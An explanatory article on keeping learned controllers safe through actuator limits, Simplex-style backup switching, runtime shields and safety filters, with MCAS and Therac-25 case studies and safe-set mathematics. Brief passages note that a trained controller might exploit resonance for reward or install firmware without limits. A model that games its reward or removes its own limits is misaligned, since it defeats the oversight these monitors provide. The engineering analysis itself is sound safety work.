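# Limiting what an AI controller can do: actuator limits, the Simplex architecture and runtime safety shields

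## Controllers, actuators and what has to be proved

Actuator limits and runtime assurance are engineering methods for keeping a machine safe when the program that steers it is too complex to verify. Engineers restrict the commands that can reach the machine, then derive safety from that restriction and the machine's physics. They do not try to show that the program, which may be a very capable neural network, will always choose well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. A persistent concern is that the restrictions can make a machine less useful. For example, a vehicle that can never exceed walking pace is fairly easy to prove harmless, but it is too slow for most transport.

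In a simple example, a small driverless vehicle is rolling towards a wall. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, here the vehicle, the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describes its present condition well enough to predict what a given command will do next. Here, those numbers are the distance to the wall and the speed. An *action*, or command, is what the controller sends, such as an amount of throttle or brake. The motor and brakes are *actuators*, which turn commands into forces. Each has an *actuator limit*, the most it can deliver or is allowed to deliver. If the tyres can slow the vehicle at no more than one g (the acceleration of a falling object), a command to brake at three g will slow it at one g.

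In a *feedback loop*, sensors measure the state of the plant, the controller computes a command, the actuators apply it, the plant moves, and the sensors measure again. The loop may run many times a second. The software has no direct connection to the plant and can only read sensors and send commands to actuators (Crenshaw, 2008, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*). So whatever goes wrong inside the controller, it can move the plant only through its commands, which engineers can limit.

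A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes mostly from training. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase the reward. The result is usually a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Properties of a learned controller are hard to prove because nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

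### Why not verify the network?

A typical tool for verifying neural networks takes a region of possible inputs (for example, all distances between 10 and 20 feet and all speeds between 5 and 10 mph) and computes, layer by layer, bounds that are certain to contain every output the network could produce from that region. If the bounds exclude every bad output, this proves that the network cannot produce one from that region. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of its inputs.

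The annual competition for such tools shows roughly what size of network they work on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem". The benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance uses networks of about 13,000 parameters with five inputs. Another, on the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, has 275 parameters and six inputs. The image benchmarks include much larger networks, up to 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved tend to be narrower. In one of them, the tool must show that a network's label for a particular picture stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. Such a proof covers only small changes to that picture, and a vehicle that steers by camera will meet pictures nobody has listed. Even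 for this narrow property, the benchmark's proposers reduced the number of layers because the full architecture is so difficult to verify.

The number of inputs matters a great deal here. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than a real camera produces, has 3,072 input values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

A safety proof also has to cover the whole control loop, including both the network and the vehicle. Suppose a tool proves that the network always commands some braking within 20 feet of the wall. Whether the vehicle stops still depends on its speed, its tyres and what the network does at each later step. The proof holds only for one fixed set of network parameters, so it no longer applies once engineers retrain the network, even on just a week of new data.

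Testing does not make up for a lack of proof, at least where the stakes are highest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes in *AC 25.1309-1B*. Under this guidance, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA treats this number as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and it separately requires that no single failure produce a catastrophe. It also accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical.

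To be 95% confident from operation alone that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, an operator would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand vehicles running continuously would take about 340 years to accumulate them, and retraining the network would restart the count. A warehouse robot does not have to meet the standard of an airliner, but the same calculation applies to whatever failure rate its owners require.

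### Proving safety for every permitted command

The way out is to prove something about *all* commands that can reach the plant, whichever of them the controller happens to choose.

The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with an example in which a programmer has a slow sorting routine that she has formally verified and a fast one that she cannot verify. She lets the fast routine rearrange the items but gives it no means of adding, deleting or altering any. When it finishes, a short verified program checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order, or the fast routine overruns its time limit, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The output is correct however the fast routine works, so the proof would still hold if she replaced that routine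 or had a person sort the list by hand.

Sha's medical example is closer to a controller. After surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine. No one can verify a patient, yet the pump must be safe however the patient uses the button.

For a machine, the argument takes two forms. In the first, the limits are so tight that no permitted sequence of commands can do harm. Consider an electric heater that can put at most 500 watts into a tank, where the tank loses 600 watts to the room whenever its water reaches 90 degrees. Water that starts cold can never reach 90 degrees, because just below that temperature it already loses more heat than the heater can supply. A learned controller may therefore run the heater in any pattern. The second form allows a wider range of commands and puts a *monitor* between the controller and the plant, a component that checks each command and lets it pass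 only under certain conditions. Engineers then prove that the commands the monitor lets through, and whatever replaces the ones it rejects, are all safe.

Neither proof assumes anything about the learned controller, so both still hold after the controller is retrained. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes.

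A program can easily check whether a list is sorted, but there is often no way to check whether a steering command is the correct one. Sha therefore accepts any command that will leave the plant in a condition from which a simple, trusted controller can keep it safe.

### The car two feet from the wall

Deciding what counts as such a condition is harder than it looks. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the safety rule, which is that it must not touch the wall, but it will hit the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second. With brakes that deliver one g, the car needs roughly 330 feet to stop. Stopping in two feet would take more than 160 g.

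The *constraint set* is the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set from which some permitted sequence of actions avoids a violation forever. The doomed car is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. At two feet from the wall, with the same brakes, the safe set contains only speeds below about 8 mph (ignoring any braking delay).

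The rule about the wall fixes the constraint set, but the safe set also depends on the actuators. If a wet road halves the grip, the stopping distance doubles, and a car that was in the safe set may now be outside it even though its state hasn't changed. Tighter actuator limits can therefore help or hurt safety, since a weaker motor makes it harder for the car to get into danger, but weaker brakes shrink the set of states from which it can recover.

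A monitor that checked only the constraint set would be nearly useless, because it would approve every command until the car hit the wall. It needs a set of states that the plant never has to leave. A set is *invariant* under a particular control law if a plant that starts inside the set and follows that law stays inside for ever. A set is *control invariant* if at least one permitted control law would keep the plant inside. The set of states from which the car can stop before the wall is control invariant, because braking as hard as possible keeps the car in that set. The larger set of states in which the car is not touching the wall is not control invariant, because it includes states from which no permitted law can prevent a collision.

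Suppose the vehicle starts in a state from which full braking would stop it short of the wall. Ten times a second, the learned controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates the position and speed the vehicle would have a tenth of a second later if it followed that command. If full braking from there would still stop it short of the wall, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise, the monitor discards the command and applies full brakes. Either way, the vehicle can still stop in time at the end of the step. If the command passed, the monitor has already checked this. If it didn't, the vehicle could stop in time at the start of the step and has been braking fully since. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the vehicle can always stop in time, however the controller chooses its commands.

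The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. It contains every state from which the system can be kept within the constraints indefinitely. For a car approaching a wall, its boundary follows from the simple formula for stopping distance. For most machines the kernel is much harder to compute, so engineers often use a smaller set that they can prove is invariant. The smaller set is just as safe, but it excludes some harmless states, and this is one of the main reasons the learned controller becomes less useful.

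The proof depends on several assumptions, though none concerns the network. First, the model of the plant must be right. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee; one remedy is to build a margin for error into the model. Second, the monitor must have accurate information about the plant's state. In a laboratory where Crenshaw worked, small computer-controlled cars sometimes collided, and her remedy was to improve how the vision software located them and to stop any car whose position was in doubt. Sha adds that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the verified software, and that the verified software must run on time. These conditions are demanding, but they concern brakes, sensors and short programs, which engineers have some practice in checking.

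They also don't show whether the vehicle does its job. If the monitor overrules the controller every few seconds, the vehicle may avoid every collision but never reach its destination. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to raise confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the controller itself. Where a simple controller would meet the requirements, they advise using it without runtime assurance.

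### Three ways to limit action

A *fixed limit* is the same in every state. It may be a smaller motor, a speed governor, or a line of software that reduces any command above a cap to the cap. It may also restrict a controller's *authority*, the share of an actuator's full range that it may use, for example by giving the learned controller a fifth of the steering range. A fixed limit requires no prediction while the machine runs, but it must suit the worst state the machine can get into. A vehicle that must always be able to stop within two feet may not exceed 8 mph, even on an empty mile of track. A slow vehicle can still hit the wall, but the speed limit makes the collision milder or shortens the distance something else needs to stop it.

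A *switch to a backup controller* leaves the learned controller its full range until the monitor finds that the next command would take the plant out of the safe set. The vehicle can therefore go at any speed on the empty track. When the monitor finds such a command, a simple verified controller takes over completely, as the full brakes did above. The drawback is that the switch is abrupt, which Hobbs and colleagues say can wear the actuators and make passengers unhappy.

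A *check that depends on the state* also needs a monitor, but it leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its *action set*, the commands it may issue at a given moment. Far from the wall, the controller may use any throttle. Closer in, it may use only a little, and at the edge of the safe set it may only brake. If the controller picks from a short list of actions, a *shield* blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. If commands vary continuously, a *safety filter* changes an unsafe command as little as it can. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a switch and a filter on an object heading for an obstacle while its controller constantly commanded full acceleration. The switch went abruptly from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filter reduced acceleration gradually and was slightly more conservative.

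*Runtime assurance* is the collective term for switches, shields and filters. An *intervention* occurs when one of them overrides or alters a command.

Of the three, the switch was the first to be worked out as a design for unverified software. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, was developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi published *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* in 1995. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the idea its slogan. From the mid-2010s, formal verification researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning as the shield, which could protect an agent both during and after training. Aircraft were using the same principle before any standard described it. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is supposed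 to stay within the range that an older, simpler controller can handle. Since 2014, a system that Hobbs and colleagues count as runtime assurance has pulled F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. The first standard, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covers unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", a phrase that Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) equates with learned components. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops the word "unmanned" from its title and offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time.

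## Choosing which actions to limit and where to enforce the limit

A designer who relies on a fixed limit must first decide which quantity to limit. If the choice is poor, the machine can still be dangerous no matter how low the limit is.

### What to limit

Most limits apply to the size of a command, such as 2 kilowatts of heat or ten degrees of steering. In software, engineers usually impose them by *clamping*, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two versions. A hard clamp leaves commands within the permitted range unchanged and sets any others to the nearest limit. A smooth clamp makes the output level off gradually as it nears the limit. If the range is −1 to 1, one common smooth clamp (the hyperbolic tangent) turns a command of 0.5 into 0.46 and a command of 1 into 0.76. This avoids an abrupt change in the response at the limit, but it weakens large commands that were already within the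 range.

Another option is to limit how fast a command may change. If a steering motor can turn a car's front wheels by at most five degrees per second, a faulty command for full lock will still turn them all the way, but it will take several seconds, and the driver can react in that time. A rate limit can also reduce safety, because it slows an emergency swerve that might have avoided a crash.

Some harm builds up over many small commands. In Sha's example, the patient with the morphine button may be safe after any single dose but in danger after ten in quick succession, so the pump has to limit the total dose over some period. Such a limit needs a running count, and somebody has to decide when the count resets, which mattered a great deal on the Boeing 737 MAX (discussed below).

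The designer can also shorten the list of commands available to the controller. For example, a program that runs a set of traffic lights can be limited to patterns that never show green to two crossing roads. The designer also has to restrict the order and timing of the patterns, because an instant change from one to another would catch cars in the middle of the junction.

### Plants that settle and plants that accumulate

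Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees when its heater is off, and each kilowatt of steady heat eventually warms it by another 20 degrees. A heater that can deliver at most 2 kW cannot push the room past 60 degrees, whatever program controls it. The reason is the same as for the tank of water: the room loses one kilowatt for every 20 degrees by which it is warmer than its surroundings, so at 60 degrees it loses all that the heater can supply. In symbols, let T be the temperature, P the heater's power in kilowatts, and C the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. Then

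C × (rate of change of T) = P − (T − 20)/20.

If P is never more than 2, the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever T is 60 or more. So a room that starts at or below 60 degrees stays at or below 60 under every control law the heater can carry out. This is stronger than control invariance, which requires only that at least one control law keep the room in that range.

Sixty degrees is too hot for people, so the designer might choose a smaller heater. A 0.5 kW heater cannot warm the room past 30 degrees, which is safer, but it may be useless because it warms the room only to 10 degrees when the surroundings are at freezing point. Keeping the room at 20 degrees on such a day would take 1 kW, and a 1 kW heater could warm it to 40 degrees in mild weather. No single cap can both keep the room comfortable in winter and prevent it from overheating in spring.

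The proof also depends on the building. If the owner doubles the insulation, each kilowatt warms the room by 40 degrees, and the 2 kW heater can bring it to 100 degrees. With the original insulation, sunshine that adds a kilowatt through the windows raises the maximum from 60 to 80. The designer has to recheck the limit whenever the plant changes.

By contrast, a cart on a level track with negligible friction can eventually reach any speed under a steady push, however small. If the motor of a 100 kg cart is limited to one newton, roughly the weight of an apple, a constant push at that limit raises the cart's speed by one centimetre per second every second. After 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, the cart is moving at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and has covered five kilometres. Halving the limit only doubles the time it takes to reach that speed.

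A fixed limit on the size of commands is enough by itself if the plant settles, but not if the effects of commands accumulate. A plant settles if something like heat loss or friction pushes back harder the further the plant goes, a property control engineers call bounded-input, bounded-output stability. They can test for it exactly in a linear plant, one whose response to two commands together is the sum of its responses to each. They apply a brief pulse of unit strength, record how far the plant deviates at each later moment, and add up the sizes of those deviations over time. The total multiplied by the largest permitted command is the largest deviation that any sequence of commands can produce. The total is 20 degrees per kilowatt for the room, where the effect of a pulse fades, and infinite for the cart, where a pulse permanently changes the speed.

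The test covers any sequence of commands, and a varying push can be worse than a steady one. Consider a load hanging from a crane, whose swing shrinks by about 6% per cycle when left alone. A steady sideways push holds it slightly off the vertical. Reversing the same push in time with the swing can build up a deviation more than 60 times as large, as long as the angles stay small. A designer who tried only steady commands would miss this, but a controller trained by trial and error might well find it if swinging the load increased its reward.

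One quantity in a machine can level off while another keeps growing. Because a real cart has friction and air resistance, capping its motor limits its speed, but the cart can still hit a wall. Limiting the total push does not help much either. A 100 kg cart that starts at rest and has a total of 100 newton-seconds of push can never exceed one metre per second, but without friction it will coast 3.6 kilometres in an hour at that speed. Keeping the cart off the wall requires a limit that depends on its state.

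### Limits that leave time for a person

In plants where the effects of commands build up over time, designers often use a fixed limit only to keep a faulty command small or slow enough for a person to correct.

Helicopter stabilisation systems are an old example. Many helicopters are hard to hold steady by hand, so the system makes small, fast corrections through actuators in the linkage between the pilot's stick and the rotor, which add their movement to the pilot's. Builders commonly limit the system to about 10% of the control range. If it fails and drives an actuator to the end of its travel, the pilot can cancel the error by moving the stick a tenth of the range the other way, and still has most of the range left. The limit barely affects stabilisation, because damping a wobble takes only small movements. Larger adjustments usually go through a separate trim actuator, which can cover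 much more of the range but moves slowly.

The limit alone does not make the helicopter safe, because a faulty command using only a tenth of the range can still roll the aircraft over if nobody corrects it. Safety also depends on a pilot noticing the fault and having time to act. A machine with nobody on board would need another way to detect and correct the fault.

comma.ai applies the same reasoning to openpilot, its driver-assistance software, in which a neural network steers an ordinary car and controls its speed. The company's current safety document, *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path so quickly that the driver cannot react safely. For the second requirement, comma.ai follows limits in ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, international standards for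 lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. Under the limits on sideways movement, the car takes 0.9 seconds at maximum actuation to move one metre off its path.

An American interstate lane is 12 feet wide and an ordinary car about six, so a centred car has about three feet (0.9 metres) on each side. The worst permitted command could put its wheels on the line in under a second. If the sideways acceleration stayed constant, the car would be four metres off its path after 1.8 seconds, more than a lane's width. The limit therefore helps mainly a driver who is already watching the road. comma.ai acknowledges this by requiring constant attention, using a monitoring system that sounds an alert when the driver is distracted, and describing alertness as necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

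### How MCAS limited each command but not the total

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on Boeing's 737 MAX, followed a fixed rule rather than a learned one, but designers of learned controllers could easily repeat a flaw in its limits.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle sets the aircraft's balance between nose-up and nose-down. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged behind the stabiliser. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), these engines made the column feel lighter than regulations allow. The FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing chose to correct this with MCAS, software that tilted the stabiliser to push the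 aircraft's nose down.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The maximum was raised because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed and must move further to achieve the same result. The new maximum was about half the stabiliser's total travel, according to AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed*, which relays a newspaper report. JATR (2019), an international review that the FAA commissioned, describes a change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

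The 0.6 and 2.5 degree figures both applied to a single activation. The FAA explains that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. When the pilot used the electric trim switch, MCAS reset, and if a faulty sensor was still reporting a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could issue another full command. The stabiliser stays where the last command leaves it, so its angle is the sum of all movements by MCAS and the pilot, and it accumulates as the cart's speed does.

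MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds. If a pilot just tapped the switch after one such movement, a second would finish about 24 seconds after the first began, bringing the total to five degrees. Under the same reset rule, the original limit of 0.6 degrees would only have delayed the problem, because five activations would move the stabiliser three degrees in about half a minute.

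The FAA found that repeated MCAS commands put the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not counter it with the elevators alone. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, faulty data from one sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it, and all 189 people on board died. The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 157 people.

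Boeing engineers had noticed the accumulation. According to the House Transportation Committee, one of them asked in June 2016 whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing had also already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors and had limited power. It could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

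The 737 MAX depended more on its crew. On every earlier Boeing airliner, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabiliser, according to the JATR report, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). MCAS overrode that cutout because it had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still turn off the trim motor with separate switches. A crew did so on the flight just before the Lion Air accident, which had the same fault, and landed safely. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew could handle the failure. But in Boeing's own simulator tests, pilots typically took about four seconds to react, and one who took more than ten found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never passed this result to the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee.

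After the second accident, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time. It activates only once per high-angle event, and its movements during that event may total at most 2.5 degrees. Touching the trim switch no longer resets these limits, which now reset only after the angle of attack falls well below the threshold.

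Boeing added another limit in case MCAS activates several times in a row. The flight control computer compares the stabiliser's present position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that value so that the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The earlier design had no such limit on the plant's state. The designers also had to decide when to reset the reference position, and the computer does so after one minute of autopilot use or after five minutes of manual flight below the activation threshold.

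### Where to enforce the limit

Where a limit is enforced matters as much as its value, because a limit is of little use if the fault that produces a bad command can also remove the limit.

The safest place to enforce a limit is usually the hardware, because the controller's software cannot override it, even after retraining. A heater with a 2 kW element cannot deliver 3 kW, and a mechanical stop limits how far a steering rack can travel.

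The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, lacked much of this protection. Its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient. The Therac-25 ran entirely under software control, and its designers left out many of the earlier hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous configuration. Computing Cases' *System Safety* describes how almost all responsibility for safe operation passed to the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

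Leveson and Turner found that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that they implicate in two of the deaths, in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. A program can therefore build up a good safety record because hardware keeps its errors from causing harm, and engineers may then trust it in a machine without that hardware. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe because people have used it extensively elsewhere. One precaution is to record each time a hardware limit acts and treat it as a possible fault in the controller.

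Missing interlocks were only one cause of the accidents. Leveson and Turner stress that such accidents usually have managerial and organisational causes too, and they note that correcting each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe. The manufacturer later added, among other fixes, an independent circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. The circuit cannot prevent the first bad pulse, but it prevents the next, whatever hardware failure or software error is responsible. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail together with the program it is supposed to guard against.

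One compromise, which openpilot uses, is a separate processor with its own firmware (a small program stored on the device). A circuit board called the panda sits between the computer that runs the neural network and the car's internal communication network. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, the panda stores a variable that determines whether control messages may reach the car. Switching on cruise control allows them, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake stops them. This check runs on the panda's own chip, whatever the neural network outputs. Its code is also much shorter than the network's, and comma.ai applies strict coding rules to it. openpilot also sends only the kinds of message that the car's manufacturer designed for driver assistance, so the car's built-in limits still apply.

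Firmware is easier to alter than a mechanical stop, though, and anyone can publish a modified version of openpilot because the code is open. In *Safety*, comma.ai tells developers not to disable the checks on excessive actuation. It requires anyone who changes the safety code to keep all the safety tests and pass them, and it bans violators from its servers. These rules don't physically stop anyone from installing firmware without limits. The learned controller could also install such firmware if it had permission to update the board.

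The easiest place to enforce the limit is in the same program as the controller, for example by clamping the network's final output. This works while the program runs correctly, but an error elsewhere in the program may overwrite the stored limit, or a crash may leave the last command in force. An engineer who updates the controller may also change the clamp by accident.

Designers can combine these arrangements, and the revised 737 MAX does so. Each of its two flight control computers recalculates the other's trim commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the computer that detects the disagreement takes over and blocks the other's commands. This guards against a failed chip but not against a mistake in the rule itself, because both computers would apply the same rule to the same data and agree. Boeing also added a software version of the mechanical switches that stop the trim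 when the pilot moves the column the opposite way. It set the software thresholds slightly outside the mechanical ones, so the software acts only if a mechanical switch fails. Neither version stops a nose-down command while MCAS is active, so the limit on MCAS's total movement remains important in that case.

Hardware limits, however, are hard to vary with circumstances. The Therac-25 produced X-rays by directing a high-intensity electron beam at a foil. A permanent cap low enough to protect a patient treated directly with electrons would have made X-ray treatment impossible. An interlock can solve this by allowing the high intensity only when a simple switch detects that the foil is in place. But no simple switch can detect whether a car has room to stop. The permitted throttle depends on both distance and speed, so the designer has to work out which combinations are safe and store the result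 in a processor.

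## Computing the states from which safety can be kept

Few machines have a safe set as simple as that of a vehicle approaching a wall. For most others, engineers must choose between methods that handle only small or specially structured plants and methods that find only part of the safe set.

### The viability kernel for the vehicle and the wall

Write x for the plant's state, u for the command and U for the set of commands the actuators can carry out. A model of the plant gives the rate at which the state changes:

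rate of change of x = f(x, u), where u is in U.

A control law assigns a command in U to each state. A set of states is control invariant if some control law keeps the plant inside it whenever it starts there. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set within the constraint set. It always exists because the union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, as the plant can follow the law for whichever set it started in.

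The vehicle's state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. The command u changes the speed at a rate between −b (full braking) and a (full acceleration), and the constraint is that d must never fall below zero. Under full braking the vehicle takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed meanwhile is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). While the vehicle is approaching the wall, the viability kernel therefore consists of the states in which

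d ≥ v²/(2b).

If the vehicle is moving away from the wall, it can stay safe from any distance. The kernel can't be any larger, because no permitted command slows the vehicle faster than b. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same set for a braking limit of 1.

Engineers can check that such a set is invariant without following every possible path. They describe the set by a function h that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues cite, the set is invariant under a given control law if h never decreases at the boundary (the theorem also requires some smoothness). For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2b), and its rate of change is −v(1 + u/b). Under full braking, u is −b and the rate is zero, so a vehicle on the boundary moves along it and comes to rest just as it reaches the wall. Any weaker braking makes h fall below zero, so full braking is the only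 command in the action set on the boundary.

### Adding a decision period

A real monitor cannot decide continuously. Suppose it decides every T seconds, and between decisions the learned controller may accelerate at up to a. In that time the vehicle can travel vT + aT²/2 and reach a speed of v + aT, from which it still has to stop. So the monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only while

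d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

This example uses a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) whose monitor decides every tenth of a second. The distances below are calculated from the formula, not measured or taken from published results.

| Acceleration limit a (m/s²) | Braking limit b (m/s²) | Distance required (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 11.41 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 23.08 |

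Cutting the learned controller's acceleration by more than half shortens the stopping distance by only 64 centimetres. Even if it could not accelerate at all, the vehicle would need 11 metres to stop. Halving the braking limit nearly doubles the distance, because that limit matters for the whole stop, while the acceleration limit matters for only a tenth of a second. A designer should therefore limit the learned controller and leave the backup controller as much braking as possible. This is harder in an electric vehicle that brakes through its motor, since a limit on the motor's force may apply in both directions. With acceleration and braking both limited to 2.5, the vehicle needs 22.03 metres.

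A limit on speed does far more. At 5 metres per second, with both of the original limits, the required distance is 3.55 metres.

The formula assumes that the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can. A monitor that checks the proposed command can be less strict. If the command is to coast at 10 metres per second, 11 metres is enough to stop, so the vehicle can keep coasting at distances where a monitor that assumed maximum acceleration would already be braking.

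Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved an equivalent condition in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, using KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot may also steer along any circular arc within its turning limits. They proved that after every decision the robot is still further from the obstacle than its stopping distance. Since a, b and T are symbols in the proof, the result holds for every choice of limits, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they fit a stronger brake.

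### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) present in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* as a game between the controller and a disturbance. The disturbance stands for everything the controller does not command, such as wind or another aircraft. The controller picks the commands that keep the plant furthest from failure, and the calculation assumes that the disturbance always takes the worst value within its bounds.

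The method divides the range of each state variable into steps, which produces a grid of states. It gives each grid point a number, its *value*, that starts as the present clearance g(x), here the distance to the wall. It then repeats an update over the whole grid:

new value of x = the smaller of g(x) and the best value the controller can guarantee one time step later.

With a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared and a time step of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 0.975 metres in the first step even under full braking. If it starts half a metre from the wall, the first update therefore gives its state a negative value. If it starts 1.5 metres away, it reaches the wall in the second step, and the state's value becomes negative at the second update. Each update extends the unsafe region one time step further back from the wall. For speeds up to 10 metres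 per second, the region stops growing after about 20 updates, because a vehicle that brakes fully from that speed stops within two seconds. The states that still have a value of zero or more form the viability kernel, to within the accuracy of the grid. The calculation also produces a backup controller, because it identifies the best command in each state.

The method requires a model and bounds on the disturbance, but the plant can be nonlinear and the safe set can have any shape. Its weakness is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a plant with three state variables needs a million grid points, and one with eight needs 10¹⁶. Storing one four-byte number for each of those 10¹⁶ points would take 40 million gigabytes, and a computer that updated a billion points per second would need about four months to update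 the grid once. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. Even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers generally do the calculation before the machine operates.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of variables. Two aircraft at the same altitude have six variables between them, two position coordinates and a heading for each. Whether they collide depends only on their relative position and the difference between their headings, so three variables are enough. Bansal and colleagues also describe ways to split a plant into smaller parts. If a ten-variable plant separates into parts with four, four and two variables, the number of cells falls from 10²⁰ to about 200 million. Researchers have used this approach to compute exact results for a ten-variable model of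 a quadrotor near hover. If the parts still affect one another, the calculation can treat that influence as a disturbance. The result is still safe but excludes more states than necessary.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and sums of squares

Another approach is to guess the form of a safe set and then prove that the guess works. A *Lyapunov function* is a measure, like energy, that is smallest at a resting point and decreases as the plant moves under a chosen control law. If the function starts below some level, it stays below that level, so the states below that level form an invariant set.

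Consider a cart whose position p and speed s must both stay between −1 and 1, and whose acceleration the controller can set anywhere in that range. Hobbs and colleagues choose the control law u = −p − s, which pulls the cart back to the centre and damps its motion, and the function

V = 1.2p² + 0.2ps + 1.1s².

V changes at a rate of −0.2p² − 2s², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. If the law's commanded acceleration exceeds the limit, V still decreases for every state with V of at most 1. The states with V of at most 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so a cart that starts in the ellipse never breaks either constraint.

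The ellipse has about 75% of the area of the viability kernel, so a monitor that used it would keep the cart safe but reject about a quarter of the states from which the cart could stay within its limits. Engineers have routine methods for finding good ellipsoids for linear plants, but for nonlinear plants the main difficulty is finding any function that works.

A *barrier certificate* has a weaker requirement than a Lyapunov function. Its function h only has to ensure that the plant cannot cross the boundary of the set, as d − v²/(2b) does for the vehicle under full braking, and need not improve throughout the set. This can permit a larger set, but someone still has to find h.

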